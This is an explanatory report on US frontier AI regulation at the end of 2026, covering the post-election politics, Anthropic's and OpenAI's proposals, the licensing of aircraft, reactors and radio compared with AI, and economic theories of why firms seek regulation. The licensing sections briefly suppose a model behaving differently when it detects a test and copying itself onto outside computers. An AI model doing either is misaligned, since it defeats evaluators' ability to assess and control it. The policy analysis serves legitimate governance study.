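Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

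The change soon affected the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor" preemption, under which a federal law displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in force. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build their successors with little human involvement (recursive self-improvement). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

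On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), with five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could stop unsafe ones. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

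The last principle differs sharply from the October draft because it would let officials act when safeguards were missing, without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei also reversed the position on state laws. He now wanted a federal bill mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and wrote that obeying it should not protect careless companies from lawsuits. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the essay came out as Washington expected Democratic control of Congress to change AI policy. The backlash and the election are both reasons to doubt that reflection alone changed Amodei's position. The new position was still better for public safety, and it could hurt his company's interests.

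Anthropic had begun to follow parts of Amodei's proposal. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Amodei wanted the law to require a three-month wait of every company, because a company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals. On its own, Anthropic planned to test a wait of only 14 days.

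In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Amodei about preemption and liability but doubted that the rules would constrain companies in practice. He thought a company could write a risk report that met the law's wording but hid what mattered. Anthropic had already prepared one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its own use. He also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given embedded evaluators the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

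The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* described Amodei's proposal as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked for a halt. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he feared that authoritarian states would get ahead. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so.

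Congress had still not passed a frontier safety law by early December. The bills most likely to pass that year concerned chips. House leaders of both parties wanted to use the annual defense bill to limit chip exports to China, and Amodei supported three such measures. These would mainly burden chip makers and Chinese buyers, so his support is weak evidence of what rules Anthropic would accept for itself.

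In the new Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wanted enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. House Democrats had already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. But Trump could veto any bill until January 2029, and most bills would need 60 votes in the Senate.

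The industry's trade groups also kept asking for one national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that conflicting state rules were hardest on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the FRONTIER Act's original plan to hold off state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

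| Company | What it asked for | Where this was tested | Position taken | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing or registration above a capability threshold, safety standards and outside audits (2023) | EU AI Act; SB 1047; SB 53 | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk class; opposed SB 1047; opposed SB 53 at first | Called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025; asked for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills in September 2026 |
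| Anthropic | National transparency law (2025); government power to block unsafe models (June 2026) | SB 1047; SB 53; its own draft bill | Got SB 1047's enforcement weakened, then gave it qualified support; endorsed SB 53; drafted a narrow blocking power that overrode some state laws | Promised to revise the draft after criticism; in November 2026 asked for wider blocking powers and a federal floor |
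| Microsoft | Licenses for highly capable models and their data centers (2023) | Ten-year ban on state AI laws; EU code of practice | Lobbyists acting for it and others supported the ban; signed the code | Did not sign the White House accord |
| Google | Regulation by existing agencies (2023) | SB 1047; ten-year ban on state AI laws; EU code of practice | Opposed SB 1047; lobbyists acting for it and others supported the ban; signed the code | Signed the White House accord |
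| Meta | Freedom to develop and release open models | SB 1047; ten-year ban on state AI laws; EU code of practice | Opposed SB 1047; lobbyists acting for it and others supported the ban; refused to sign the code | Funded candidates who opposed strict rules; signed the White House accord |
| xAI | Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause | SB 1047; Colorado's AI law; EU code of practice | Musk supported SB 1047; xAI sued over Colorado's law and signed only the code's safety chapter | Signed the White House accord |

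## How does licensing frontier AI compare with licensing aircraft, reactors and radio stations?

Several of the AI bills that members of Congress wrote in 2026 would let officials stop a dangerous model, but few would require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Aircraft, nuclear reactors and broadcasting stations have needed permission for decades. Their licenses cover different things, so licensing AI like aircraft would differ considerably from licensing it like reactors.

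### Aircraft and pilots

The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required separate examinations for aircraft and pilots. An owner applied to the Department of Commerce to register an aircraft. From January 1927, the Secretary of Commerce could first require full details of a new applicant's design, the calculations behind it, and the materials and methods of construction. The department then rated the aircraft's airworthiness and could examine it again in service. The Secretary could accept reports from qualified employees of the manufacturer, so the department didn't have to do all this work itself. Pilots had to pass periodic examinations.

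The Secretary could suspend or revoke any of these certificates. The holder then had 20 days to ask for a public hearing. The Secretary had to hold it within another 20 days and decide within 10 days after it ended. If the Secretary missed a deadline, the revocation was invalid.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now does this job, issues one certificate for a design, another for the factory and a third for each aircraft. To get a design approved, a manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which rules apply, then shows by calculation and testing that the design meets them. An airliner's structure must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Everybody aboard a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. The manufacturer runs most of the tests, and FAA staff or people the FAA has authorized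 check the results. The FAA can also ground a whole design, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people.

### Reactors

A reactor license covers one plant at one site. Under the 1954 law that let private companies own reactors, a company needed the Atomic Energy Commission's permission twice. Before building, it submitted a preliminary safety analysis of the design and the site. The commission's staff and an independent committee of experts reviewed the analysis, and the public could take part in a hearing. After building, the company submitted a final analysis and applied for a license to operate. The individual operators who ran the reactor's controls also needed licenses.

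The applicant has to give "reasonable assurance" that the nuclear plant will not endanger the public. It does this largely by analyzing possible accidents. For example, it assumes that the largest cooling pipe breaks and calculates how hot the metal around the fuel will get before emergency cooling takes over. Since the 1970s, the limit has been 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Government reviewers check the calculation, and inspectors watch the company test the finished plant.

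The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing in 1975, partly because its predecessor had been promoting nuclear power while regulating it. The commission can order a reactor to shut down immediately. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner could not restart the plant without the commission's consent. Since 1989 companies have been able to get a standard design approved in advance, which makes reactor licensing a little more like aircraft licensing.

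### Radio stations

A broadcast license permits the use of one channel, at a set power and place, for a limited time. Under the 1927 Radio Act and the 1934 law that replaced it, an applicant first gets a permit to build a station, then builds it, tests the signal and applies for the license. The applicant has to show that it meets the rules on citizenship and finances, will not cause too much interference, and will serve the public interest.

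Engineers can use a station's power, antenna and distance from other stations to predict interference, but nobody can measure whether it serves the public interest. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew the license of KFKB, John Brinkley's station in Kansas, where he prescribed his own medicines on the air to listeners he had never examined. A federal court upheld the decision. Brinkley was a dangerous quack, but the commission based its decision on what he broadcast. Licenses now last eight years, and the government renews nearly all of them.

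### What an AI license would cover

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, is the best-known early statement of how licensing AI might work. The co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and ways to make developers comply, the strongest of which was a license. The license could cover the release of a model or, more strictly, its development. An applicant would have to assess the model's dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, base its release decision on what they found, and monitor the model afterward. A regulator could withhold or withdraw the license from a developer that did not meet the standards.

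The Senate witnesses of May 2023 had similar ideas, but disagreed about what the applicant should have to prove. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Gary Marcus wanted developers to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and to give it something like a nutrition label listing its data, biases and limits. This would require more than aircraft certification does, because the FAA doesn't consider whether a new airliner is needed. Sam Altman's idea of a threshold for manipulative models would require officials to decide which kinds of persuasion are harmful, a judgment close to those that broadcast regulators make.

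By December 2026 several more detailed proposals were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican. A narrower bill would cover emergency shutdowns (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company itself, much as national banks are licensed (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

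| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests | Is permission needed first? | How officials could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Yes, before release | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Models, including those a company uses only internally | Government evaluators inside the company | Not a formal license, but models must meet government standards | Commerce Secretary blocks release or issues an emergency order |
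| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Independent verifiers and auditors | No | Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Costly, high-earning systems offered to others | Nobody before release | No | Homeland Security orders a slowdown or shutdown |
| National AI Charter Act | The company, with reapproval every ten years | Government testing facilities | Yes, for the company and for high-risk systems | Withhold approval or order a shutdown |

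Only the MONITOR Act and Jayapal's framework clearly propose licenses. Jayapal's is more drastic, because Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and her outline doesn't define an AI company. The original FRONTIER Act, as quoted by Crowell & Moring, would let the Commerce Secretary act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could therefore release a model without showing that it was safe, and the government would have to find the danger.

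The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. Licenses for aircraft, reactors and radio stations include no such limits. Hashim and colleagues say the bill's biggest problem is that most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

The Senate has made less progress. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block releases. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

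### Deciding which models to cover

Licensing every AI model would be absurd, so nearly all the proposals set a threshold. The most common is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A developer can estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is covered. A model with 800 billion parameters and the same data takes about 0.96 × 10^26 and falls below the threshold, even though it might be almost as capable.

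The great advantage of this threshold is that a developer knows before training starts whether the rules will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with an eighth of the operations, well below the threshold. Developers can also gain ability without adding much to the training total, by training a small model on a larger one's answers or letting a finished model work longer on each problem. The threshold can also cover models that pose little danger, such as a huge one that only forecasts the weather.

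The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by counting later substantial modifications as well as the original training, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, responds to the rest of the problem by saying that Congress could replace outdated numbers without rewriting the whole law. That's true, but Congress may be slow to do it.

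Thresholds based on capability, which Altman preferred, address the danger directly. For example, the strictest rules might apply to any model that could help an amateur make a new virus. But a developer has to train the model to find out whether it can. Testers can also miss an ability if they prompt the model badly or give it the wrong tools, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It is more sensible to combine measures of computing power and capability, using the first to decide who must run tests and the test results to decide which precautions follow. Anderljung and colleagues also discussed computing power as a practical starting point.

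Financial thresholds can also miss dangerous systems. The Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the Act would exclude a new model during its first months on sale, however dangerous it was.

### A hypothetical model applies for a license

Suppose a company wants to train a programming assistant with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under reactor-style licensing, it would apply for a license before training began. It could describe its data center, staff and protection against theft, and inspectors could check these against existing security standards.

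The company would then have to analyze possible accidents, such as a customer asking the model for help with a biological weapon or the model copying itself onto outside computers. A reactor engineer can calculate the temperature that follows a broken pipe, but nobody can work out from a model's size and training data what dangerous abilities it will have. There is also no equivalent of the 2,200-degree limit. Without an agreed test to apply before training starts, a regulator would have to either refuse the permit or grant it on a guess.

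Under an aircraft-style certificate, the company could train the model first and treat it as a prototype. Evaluators would set it hacking exercises on an isolated network and check whether it gave useful help with dangerous biology. Companies already run these tests, but there is no agreed passing score and no way to confirm that the testers have seen everything the model can do. Unlike an airliner's wing, a model may perform differently when it is being tested.

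Once a model was licensed, checking each copy would be easier than checking each new aircraft. The FAA has to check that every plane matches the approved design, but copies of a model are identical, and a regulator could confirm this by comparing files. Changes would be harder to handle than for an aircraft, because the old test results might no longer apply if the company trained the model further or gave it new tools.

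The aircraft route requires test results, which evaluators can at least partly provide, but it leaves the public unprotected while the company trains and tests the model. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so neither a license covering only release nor Lieu's bill, which excludes structured testing, would have applied to it. A better license would combine parts of both routes by requiring a security permit before training and test results before the company uses the model internally. The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use comes close to the second requirement.

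### Can such a license work?

Many researchers doubt that older technologies can teach much about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and summarizes the critics' reasons: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single kind of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is still useful. That seems right for licensing, where the differences show which parts of older licensing systems need replacing.

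The lack of an accepted measure of safety is the most serious problem. Regulators have licensed technologies without one before. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a group of companies start building the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it could run safely there. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the companies would still have to prove the reactor's safety before running it. They got their license, and in 1966 part of the core melted, though nobody was hurt. The case shows that a regulator can grant permission in stages while research continues, but also that companies and officials find it hard to stop after spending a lot of money.

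Officials could also regulate how a company works instead of trying to certify that a model is safe. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept its model files secure. These audits are useful, but a company can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

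The government can shut a reactor, ground an aircraft or seal a transmitter, but it can't recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Supporters of licensing therefore argue that the decision should come before release. Withdrawing permission works well enough for models that stay on a company's own computers. The government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 would have achieved little if the company had already released them for download.

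The license would also not cover developers abroad. The 1926 aviation law required foreign aircraft to get American authorization to enter the country and barred them from carrying passengers or goods between American cities. A government could likewise require a license for any model offered to its citizens, but this would not stop a foreign laboratory from building a dangerous one. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which participating countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict supplies of essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Others in the review warn that a rival will reject any arrangement that locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. The lack of control over foreign developers is a good reason to seek international agreements but a weak reason to leave domestic developers unregulated,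 because an American company's model can do harm whatever happens in China.

The bills' treatment of small developers is easier to defend. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, "large" developers have $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. They would have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. A smaller company that passed the computing threshold would have to provide only transparency and incident reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said in a statement that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of navigating red tape.

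Thresholds of this kind help open models less. Even a well-funded company can't withdraw a model once it has been published, so a license that required companies to be able to do so would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Some people would welcome this, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. But researchers outside the big AI companies rely on open models, as do firms that don't want to depend on a competitor. A fairer rule would ban publication only when tests found a specific, serious danger, which again requires good tests.

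A regulator would also need people who understand frontier AI, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, a practice that goes back to the 1926 Act. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA about flight-control software involved in both crashes. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests avoiding this problem by licensing independent verifiers, who could include former AI company engineers and people from the insurance industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, therefore, the verifier would need a license even though the model would not. A verifier might still go easy on a developer that was paying it, but the government could then revoke the verifier's license. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not depend on the companies for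 their pay, but the government would have to compete with those companies to hire them.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

None of the frontier AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a license, and neither does US federal AI policy.

The European Union's rules are the strictest. A company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The company doesn't have to wait for approval, so the notification is a form of registration. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring,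 will require an assessment before sale, usually by the company itself, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Transparency, safety plans and incident reports are the common core of the three state laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026):

- **California:** SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to report on new models when they release them. A separate law signed on 9 September sets rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, as The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reported.
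- **New York:** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with duties much like California's. It also requires large developers to register with the state.
- **Illinois:** Developers will need an annual independent audit of their compliance from 2028, as Tam, in *United States*, explains.

State officials can punish a company for failing to publish or report, but the company doesn't need their approval to release a model. California and New York also count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a model that helped many criminals do moderate harm might not qualify. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that the more demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Utah's modest bill, which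 would have required safety plans and incident reports, still died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law. An executive order from earlier in 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, under an accord that is not legally binding.

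In practice, a company might hesitate to release a model that officials disliked. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The government's main legal tool so far has been export control, which the office of Rep. Ted Lieu considers an awkward way to shut down a model. Export licenses determine which foreigners may receive a technology, so an American company can't use one to show its customers at home that a model is safe.

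## Whose interests does a request for regulation serve?

A license or an audit costs a company money and may delay its products, so it is odd for a company to ask for one. Economists have suggested that the rule may hurt competitors more than the company, stop them from undercutting a company that wants to be careful, or prevent something worse. A company can have all these reasons at once, but each would lead it to want a somewhat different rule.

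### How a rule can pay the firms it binds

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule takes $1 a year from each of 200 million consumers and gives the money to ten firms. Each firm gains $20 million, so it will pay for lobbyists, but no consumer will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save a dollar. Politicians therefore hear mostly from the firms. Stigler listed what an industry might want from them: subsidies, limits on new competitors, handicaps for substitute products, and official prices. Insull had asked for two of these when he proposed exclusive territories and price control.

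Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because heavy trucks took their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He found higher limits in states where farmers had more trucks and in states where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, on which they faced little competition from trucks.

Politicians can't easily defend such rules by saying an industry wanted them. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle pointed to laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws out of religious conviction, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, so the bootleggers didn't have to argue for them in public.

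The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in June 2023. He cast people who feared AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who hoped for a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that strict rules might burden, so he also had a financial interest in the outcome. Yandle's story doesn't settle whether the Baptists are right, and a law can be good even if it enriches bootleggers.

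Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from raising its competitors' costs. In their model, a dominant firm sets the market price and small firms follow it. If the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) rises, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its own average cost does at its current level of sales. For example, a firm that sells 100 million units at $10 each, with an average cost of $7, earns $300 million. If a rule adds 20 cents to its average cost and 50 cents to the price, it earns $330 million from the same number of units. The firm might gain even if the price rises by less than its average cost, because it can also adjust how much it sells.

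In this model the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The supply elasticity, εₛ, is the percentage by which the small firms then increase their output. If ε is 1, εₛ is 2 and the dominant firm has half the market, the bottom line comes to 2. A rule that costs the small firms $1 a unit then raises the price by 50 cents, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers hardly react to prices, almost the whole dollar goes into the price.

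Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first. They mentioned product standards and other government regulations as possible tools. A critique published by the Cato Institute called the theory no more valid than the older one about selling below cost, in which the predator always loses more than its victims. That objection is weaker for government rules, because a rule can cost every firm the same amount and still hurt small firms far more.

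Suppose every AI developer has to spend $20 million a year on testing, lawyers and audits. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. The small company might have to close or sell itself, and others like it might never start.

A fixed cost of this kind doesn't change the marginal cost, though, so it doesn't raise prices while the small company stays in business. The large company gains only if small competitors leave or stay away, and only if customers saw their products as alternatives to its own. If its sales then hold steady, any price rise above 0.1 percent covers its $20 million cost.

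### Companies that backed a climate bill

A real bill offers better evidence on whether companies behave this way. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but never passed the Senate, would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The aluminum company Alcoa campaigned for it, although smelting aluminum uses enormous amounts of electricity. Kennard (2020) explains in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, while its competitor Noranda bought electricity from a utility that burned mostly coal. Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill became law.

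Kennard, a political scientist, modeled two firms that sell the same product. A rule adds a different amount to each firm's cost per unit, and each firm's profit is

(α − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² / 9

where α measures the demand for the product. If α is 12, each firm earns 16 before the rule. If the rule adds 1 to the first firm's unit cost and 4 to the second's, the first firm's profit rises to about 21.8 and the second's falls to about 2.8. But if it adds 3 and 4, the first firm's profit falls to about 11.1, even though the rule still costs it less than its competitor. A firm gains only if its costs rise by less than half as much as its competitor's, so a slight advantage isn't enough to make it lobby for a rule.

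To test this, Kennard identified 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it had reported lobbying and had also publicly backed the bill. She could not observe what the bill would have cost each firm's competitors, so she estimated it in two ways, from the share of competitors in zip codes that relied heavily on coal for electricity and from the share in zip codes with coal reserves. Missing data cut the two analyses to 2,722 and 531 observations.

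A firm was about 70 percent more likely to lobby for the bill when its competitors were one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more exposed than average. If 1 firm in 100 would otherwise have lobbied for it, 1.7 in 100 would do so. Whether the firm itself was in a coal-dependent area made little difference.

Kennard warns that these are only correlations. Some executives may have supported the bill because their customers wanted them to, or out of concern for the climate. Still, the results fit her theory better than the common assumption that companies consider only what a rule will cost them.

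Companies don't always know in advance that a regulation will benefit them. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required more renewable energy. It then found that the requirement burdened competitors with older natural gas plants more than it burdened Xcel. In 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement.

### When a careful company needs a law

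A company can also want a rule even if it has no cost advantage. Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to slow down for safety testing or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

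Now suppose the government imposes a penalty above 1 on racing. If B slows down, A gets 4 minus the penalty by racing, which is less than the 3 it gets by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 minus the penalty by racing, which is less than the 0 it gets by slowing down. Slowing down is therefore the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. Each ends up with 3, and neither pays the penalty.

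The developers' choices depend on the penalty they expect. If the government fines one offender in five, a fine of 4 amounts to an expected penalty of only 0.8, so both would keep racing. A law with large fines and few inspectors could therefore have no effect. The same is true of a law that binds only A because B is in another country.

Amodei asked for a compulsory wait much longer than the one his own company planned to test, which fits this model well. An opinion piece in Common Dreams says the fear that less careful companies or China will race ahead is a standard collective-action problem, which calls for agreements backed by law, monitoring and enforcement.

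The model doesn't include a reason why both developers earn more by slowing down. They might avoid a disaster, which would be good for everybody. They might also save money on computing and charge customers more for older models, as a cartel would. A private agreement between competitors to delay their products could break antitrust law, so even developers with good motives have a reason to ask the government to arrange the delay.

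### Averting a stricter law

Companies may also restrain themselves so that nobody demands a law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Their argument depends on the fact that citizens must spend time and money to campaign for a law.

Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to citizens, and campaigning for it would cost them $4 million. They will campaign, because they come out $6 million ahead. If the industry voluntarily provides $7 million worth of protection, the law would add only $3 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The citizens don't campaign, and they are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won. The industry avoids the strict law, so it may be better off too.

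The three economists also found that releases of toxic chemicals fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that companies cleaned up more when they faced a bigger threat of regulation. Early self-governance isn't necessarily a trick, but companies have less reason to restrain themselves if citizens have no realistic chance of getting a law. The molecular biologists who fought Kennedy's bill could point to the NIH guidelines as a reason not to pass it.

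A mild law can have the same effect as voluntary restraint, especially if it overrides stricter ones. Companies usually say they want preemption because following one national rule costs less than following 50 state rules. But a single rule would save that money whether it was strict or lenient.

### What to look for in a proposal

Each motive would lead a company to write a different law. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would write rules that covered them, with high fixed costs and no exemptions. One that wanted to slow down without being overtaken would need to cover every serious competitor but could exempt firms too far behind to catch up, and it would want penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from racing. The prospect of being sued for damages also discourages racing. A company trying to avert a strict law would prefer one that required it to publish reports that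 nobody could use to stop it.

| Motive | Size threshold | Small firms and open models | State laws | Liability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Low enough to catch challengers | No exemption | Little interest | Protection only for approved firms | Strict against firms without approval |
| Making it safe to slow down | Covers every firm that could take the lead | Exempt if far behind | A national minimum is enough | Keep it | Penalty larger than the gain from racing |
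| Averting a stricter law | High or vague | Wide exemptions | Override stricter ones | Protection for firms that comply | Weak |
| One rule instead of many | Any, if uniform | Any, if uniform | Override them all | One national standard | Any, if uniform |

A single feature of a proposal is seldom enough to show whose interests it serves. A high threshold, for example, suits both a company that wants to slow down and one that wants to avert a stricter law. The proposal's enforcement provisions are a better way to tell those two motives apart. Readers can judge from the text which interests a proposal would serve, but not what its sponsor believes.

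### OpenAI's proposals

Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* called Altman's 2023 licensing proposal a familiar move by companies with a large market share. It quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who worried that OpenAI and Google could use such rules to slow competitors that lacked the money or lawyers to comply. He also feared that companies would choose what the public could hold them accountable for.

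At the Senate hearing, Altman said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open models, and he acknowledged the danger that regulation could impose a burden OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. A few days later, he and his co-founders wrote in OpenAI's statement on superintelligence that models below a significant threshold should not need licenses or audits.

These exemptions would have protected most small companies, but not necessarily the ones that threatened OpenAI. In spring 2023 xAI and Mistral were only a few weeks old. A threshold just above the best existing models would have applied to OpenAI and Google first, but newcomers would have needed a license as soon as they caught up. Without a number for the threshold, nobody could tell how much the license requirement would protect the leading companies.

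The rest of the 2023 proposal doesn't look like an attempt to avoid strict regulation. Altman did not ask Congress to override state laws or to shield developers from lawsuits, and he wanted an agency that could revoke licenses. The proposal's text is consistent with either a wish to make it safe for developers to slow down or a wish to hold off new competitors.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked that companies that voluntarily let the government review their models get "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" on frontier security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said that escaping "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive. A company that wanted to avert a stricter law would propose almost exactly this exchange.

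By June 2026 OpenAI had added compulsory duties to its proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out its plan for federal law, and thezvi reproduces a summary of the plan in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models. The center could recommend precautions, but OpenAI wrote that the center's role was "not to approve or block deployments". According to the summary, it was unclear what would happen if the tests found a model too dangerous to release.

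OpenAI also wanted Congress to put into federal law what California, New York and Illinois had passed or were considering, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan. OpenAI would have to follow those state laws anyway, so a federal version would add little to its obligations. It would also bind any competitors the state laws didn't cover.

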